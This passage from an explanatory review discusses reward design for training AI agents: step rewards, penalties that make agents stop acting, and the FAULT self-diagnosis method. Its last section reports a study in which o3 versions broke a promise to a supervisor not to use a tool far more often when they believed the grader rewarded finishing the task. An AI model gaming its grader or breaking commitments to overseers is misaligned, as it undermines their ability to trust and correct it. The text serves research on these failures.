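Successful and failed attempts contained lookups about equally often, so after normalization within the group, a lookup's own advantage was only +0.05. The method then added the advantage for the outcome, which was about −0.87 in failed attempts. Lookups ended up with an average advantage of −0.65, so training discouraged the calls the reward was meant to encourage. The new rewards also reduced the share of the training signal that went to calls fully or partly matching the reference, from 86.4% to 47.5%.

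These effects probably explain only part of the drop. An outcome reward also penalizes lookups in failed attempts, and Modecrua and colleagues attribute only 5% of the larger model's 14-point gap to the reversed advantages. They attribute 25% to dilution and 70% to a lower learning rate in the run with step rewards. But a lower learning rate can't easily explain why the agent from that run scored lower than the untrained one.

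For the smaller model, the learning rates were closer, but the agent with step rewards had 116 updates and the outcome-only agent had 60. The outcome-only run declined sharply after update 70, so longer training may account for some of the difference.

The remedy is to set each reward from data. Modecrua and colleagues measured how strongly each type of tool call was associated with success. They cut the reward for lookups to zero, because lookups can be useful but don't distinguish good attempts from bad ones, and adjusted the reward for unmatched database changes to −0.1. They also reduced the weight of the outcome advantage and checked that the final advantages had the intended signs.

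Calibration removed the harm, but it beat the outcome reward by only three or four attempts out of 200. Developers can run the same check on existing attempts before training starts.

### Penalties that teach an agent to do nothing

Li and Shi argue that software can recognize bad actions more reliably than progress. For example, a rule can detect that an agent deleted a database, but not that the agent is close to fixing a bug. Penalties on bad actions take little computation and are hard to exploit, but used alone they lead to what Li and Shi call the inaction trap.

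Suppose all four attempts at a task fail. Two break a rule and get −1, while one works carefully, one does nothing, and both get 0. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so GRPO gives both the careful and the idle attempt an advantage of +1. Since any real attempt risks a violation, the agent gradually learns to stop trying. This failure shows up as violations and useful actions disappearing together.

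In theorem proving with a 30-billion-parameter model, penalizing failed proof moves reduced the success rate to zero in all three runs. Adding a reward for progress prevented this in only one of three runs. When training used rewards without penalties, the success rate did not fall to zero in any run.

Li and Shi's full method keeps the outcome reward and penalizes only specific actions that a rule can check. It also rewards the compliant alternative, starts from a few demonstrations of it, and phases out the extra rewards once the agent follows the rules. They tested penalties for destructive commands on Terminal-Bench with a 4-billion-parameter agent. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five runs.

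| Measure | Outcome reward only | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 12.2% ± 7.6 | 9.7% ± 6.0 |
| Violations per attempt | 3.71 ± 0.52 | 0.66 ± 0.63 |
| Productive actions per attempt | About 4 | About 13 |

Violations fell by more than 80%, and the agent became more active. However, it rarely completed a task under either method, so the experiment can't show whether penalties would make a capable agent less successful.

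The choice of rules also matters. In airline customer service, general rules such as confirming before a risky call made the agent stop acting within a few iterations. Rules taken from the airline's policy, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, avoided this but on average did no better than the outcome reward alone.

Li and Shi also tried replacing the rules with the agent's own judgment of whether it had broken them. In one test, the agent reported every violation, and 94% of its reports were correct. Agents trained on penalties from these judgments still averaged 0.94 violations per attempt and never completed the task.

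The equivalent rule gave 0.38 violations and 33% success. But the success rate had a standard deviation of 47 points over three runs, which is what one perfect run and two complete failures would produce, so the rule was not reliable either. Both methods used penalties but gave no credit for compliance. In airline service, the agent's self-criticism predicted failures much better than rules, with an F1 of 0.63 against 0.23, but training with self-criticism as the reward left the agent with a success rate of zero.

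### Checked diagnoses with a bounded penalty

If step scores are unreliable, developers can limit how much influence they have. VeriGate does so by using them only when every attempt in a group fails. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *My FAULT*, instead check the evidence for each score and cap its effect. Their method, FAULT, has four stages:

1. The agent reads its finished attempt and the result, then lists its errors. Each entry has an error type, a step number and an exact quotation from that step.
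2. A program discards any entry whose quotation does not appear in the step.
3. A regression compares successes and failures at the same task and sets a higher price on error types associated with failure.
4. The prices determine a total penalty for the attempt, which FAULT divides among the steps with errors.

Suppose a ten-step attempt contains a forgotten heating step, weighted 1.0, and a repeated search, weighted 0.2. Adding the weights and dividing by the number of steps gives a score of 0.12. With a penalty strength of 0.5, the total penalty is 0.06, of which 0.05 comes from the forgotten step. For tasks that either succeed or fail, the cap keeps the total penalty below the difference in reward between success and failure, so a flawed success still ranks above a failure. Training also excludes the text of the diagnoses, so the agent gets no direct reward for reporting fewer errors.

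Dividing the penalty by the number of steps could encourage padding, because adding ten harmless steps would halve it. This doesn't seem to have happened. Late in training on ALFWorld, attempts with FAULT averaged 12 steps, compared with about 22 for GRPO. It probably helped that FAULT can penalize repeated searches and discounts late success.

The next table compares 4-billion-parameter agents that all started from the same model, which had already learned to diagnose errors.

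| Method | ALFWorld success | WebShop score | Accuracy on search questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.6% | 82.2 | 45.7% |
| GiGPO | 80.6% | 83.5 | 46.5% |
| FAULT | 91.0% | 88.5 | 43.8% |

FAULT solved 14 more ALFWorld tasks than GiGPO, a large gain. The WebShop comparison is less fair because only FAULT trained on partial credit. On search questions, where attempts have at most four steps, FAULT did worse than both alternatives.

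Which safeguard matters is harder to establish. A version with fixed prices and no cap still reached 89.6% on ALFWorld, two tasks fewer than the full method, so there is little evidence the cap was necessary. Keeping the penalty strength constant gave only 79.1%, below GiGPO. The full method's most important protection may therefore be its schedule, which starts with weak penalties, strengthens them and then reduces them to zero. A version with constant penalties and a frozen diagnoser reached 82.8%, so updating the diagnoser may not have helped. Zhu and colleagues caution that these runs were not matched controls.

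A genuine quotation also doesn't prove that the step was a mistake. On held-out attempts before reinforcement learning, the diagnoser located the main error to within two steps only 48% of the time, short of the researchers' 60% target. Its penalties were still informative. In 300 failed attempts, the step it penalized most heavily was the one an independent judge considered decisive in 82 cases, compared with 21 for GiGPO. The diagnoser also found a larger share of the errors as training went on, so there was no sign that the agent had learned to hide them.

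### Learning to please the grader

Measuring success on held-out tasks can also miss when a model does a task well only because it believes a grader rewards this. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty, while the other copy's documents swapped the two preferences.

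In the test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needs the tool to finish a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Before the documents, the late version had broken its promise about as often as it did when it believed the grader rewarded finishing. Its honesty in the other condition therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless coding-style choices. Averaged over 14 evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers, although the increase was unclear on some evaluations. Their preferences between other authorities changed much less.

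The experiments did not test step-level graders; the documents describe a grader that scores code. Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on outcome rewards is the main cause of the problem, so avoiding step scores does not protect against it. A model might learn more about its grader from frequent scores, or those scores might catch dishonest shortcuts that an outcome reward misses. Developers could test this by training otherwise identical agents with and without step scores, then giving both the same conflicting documents.
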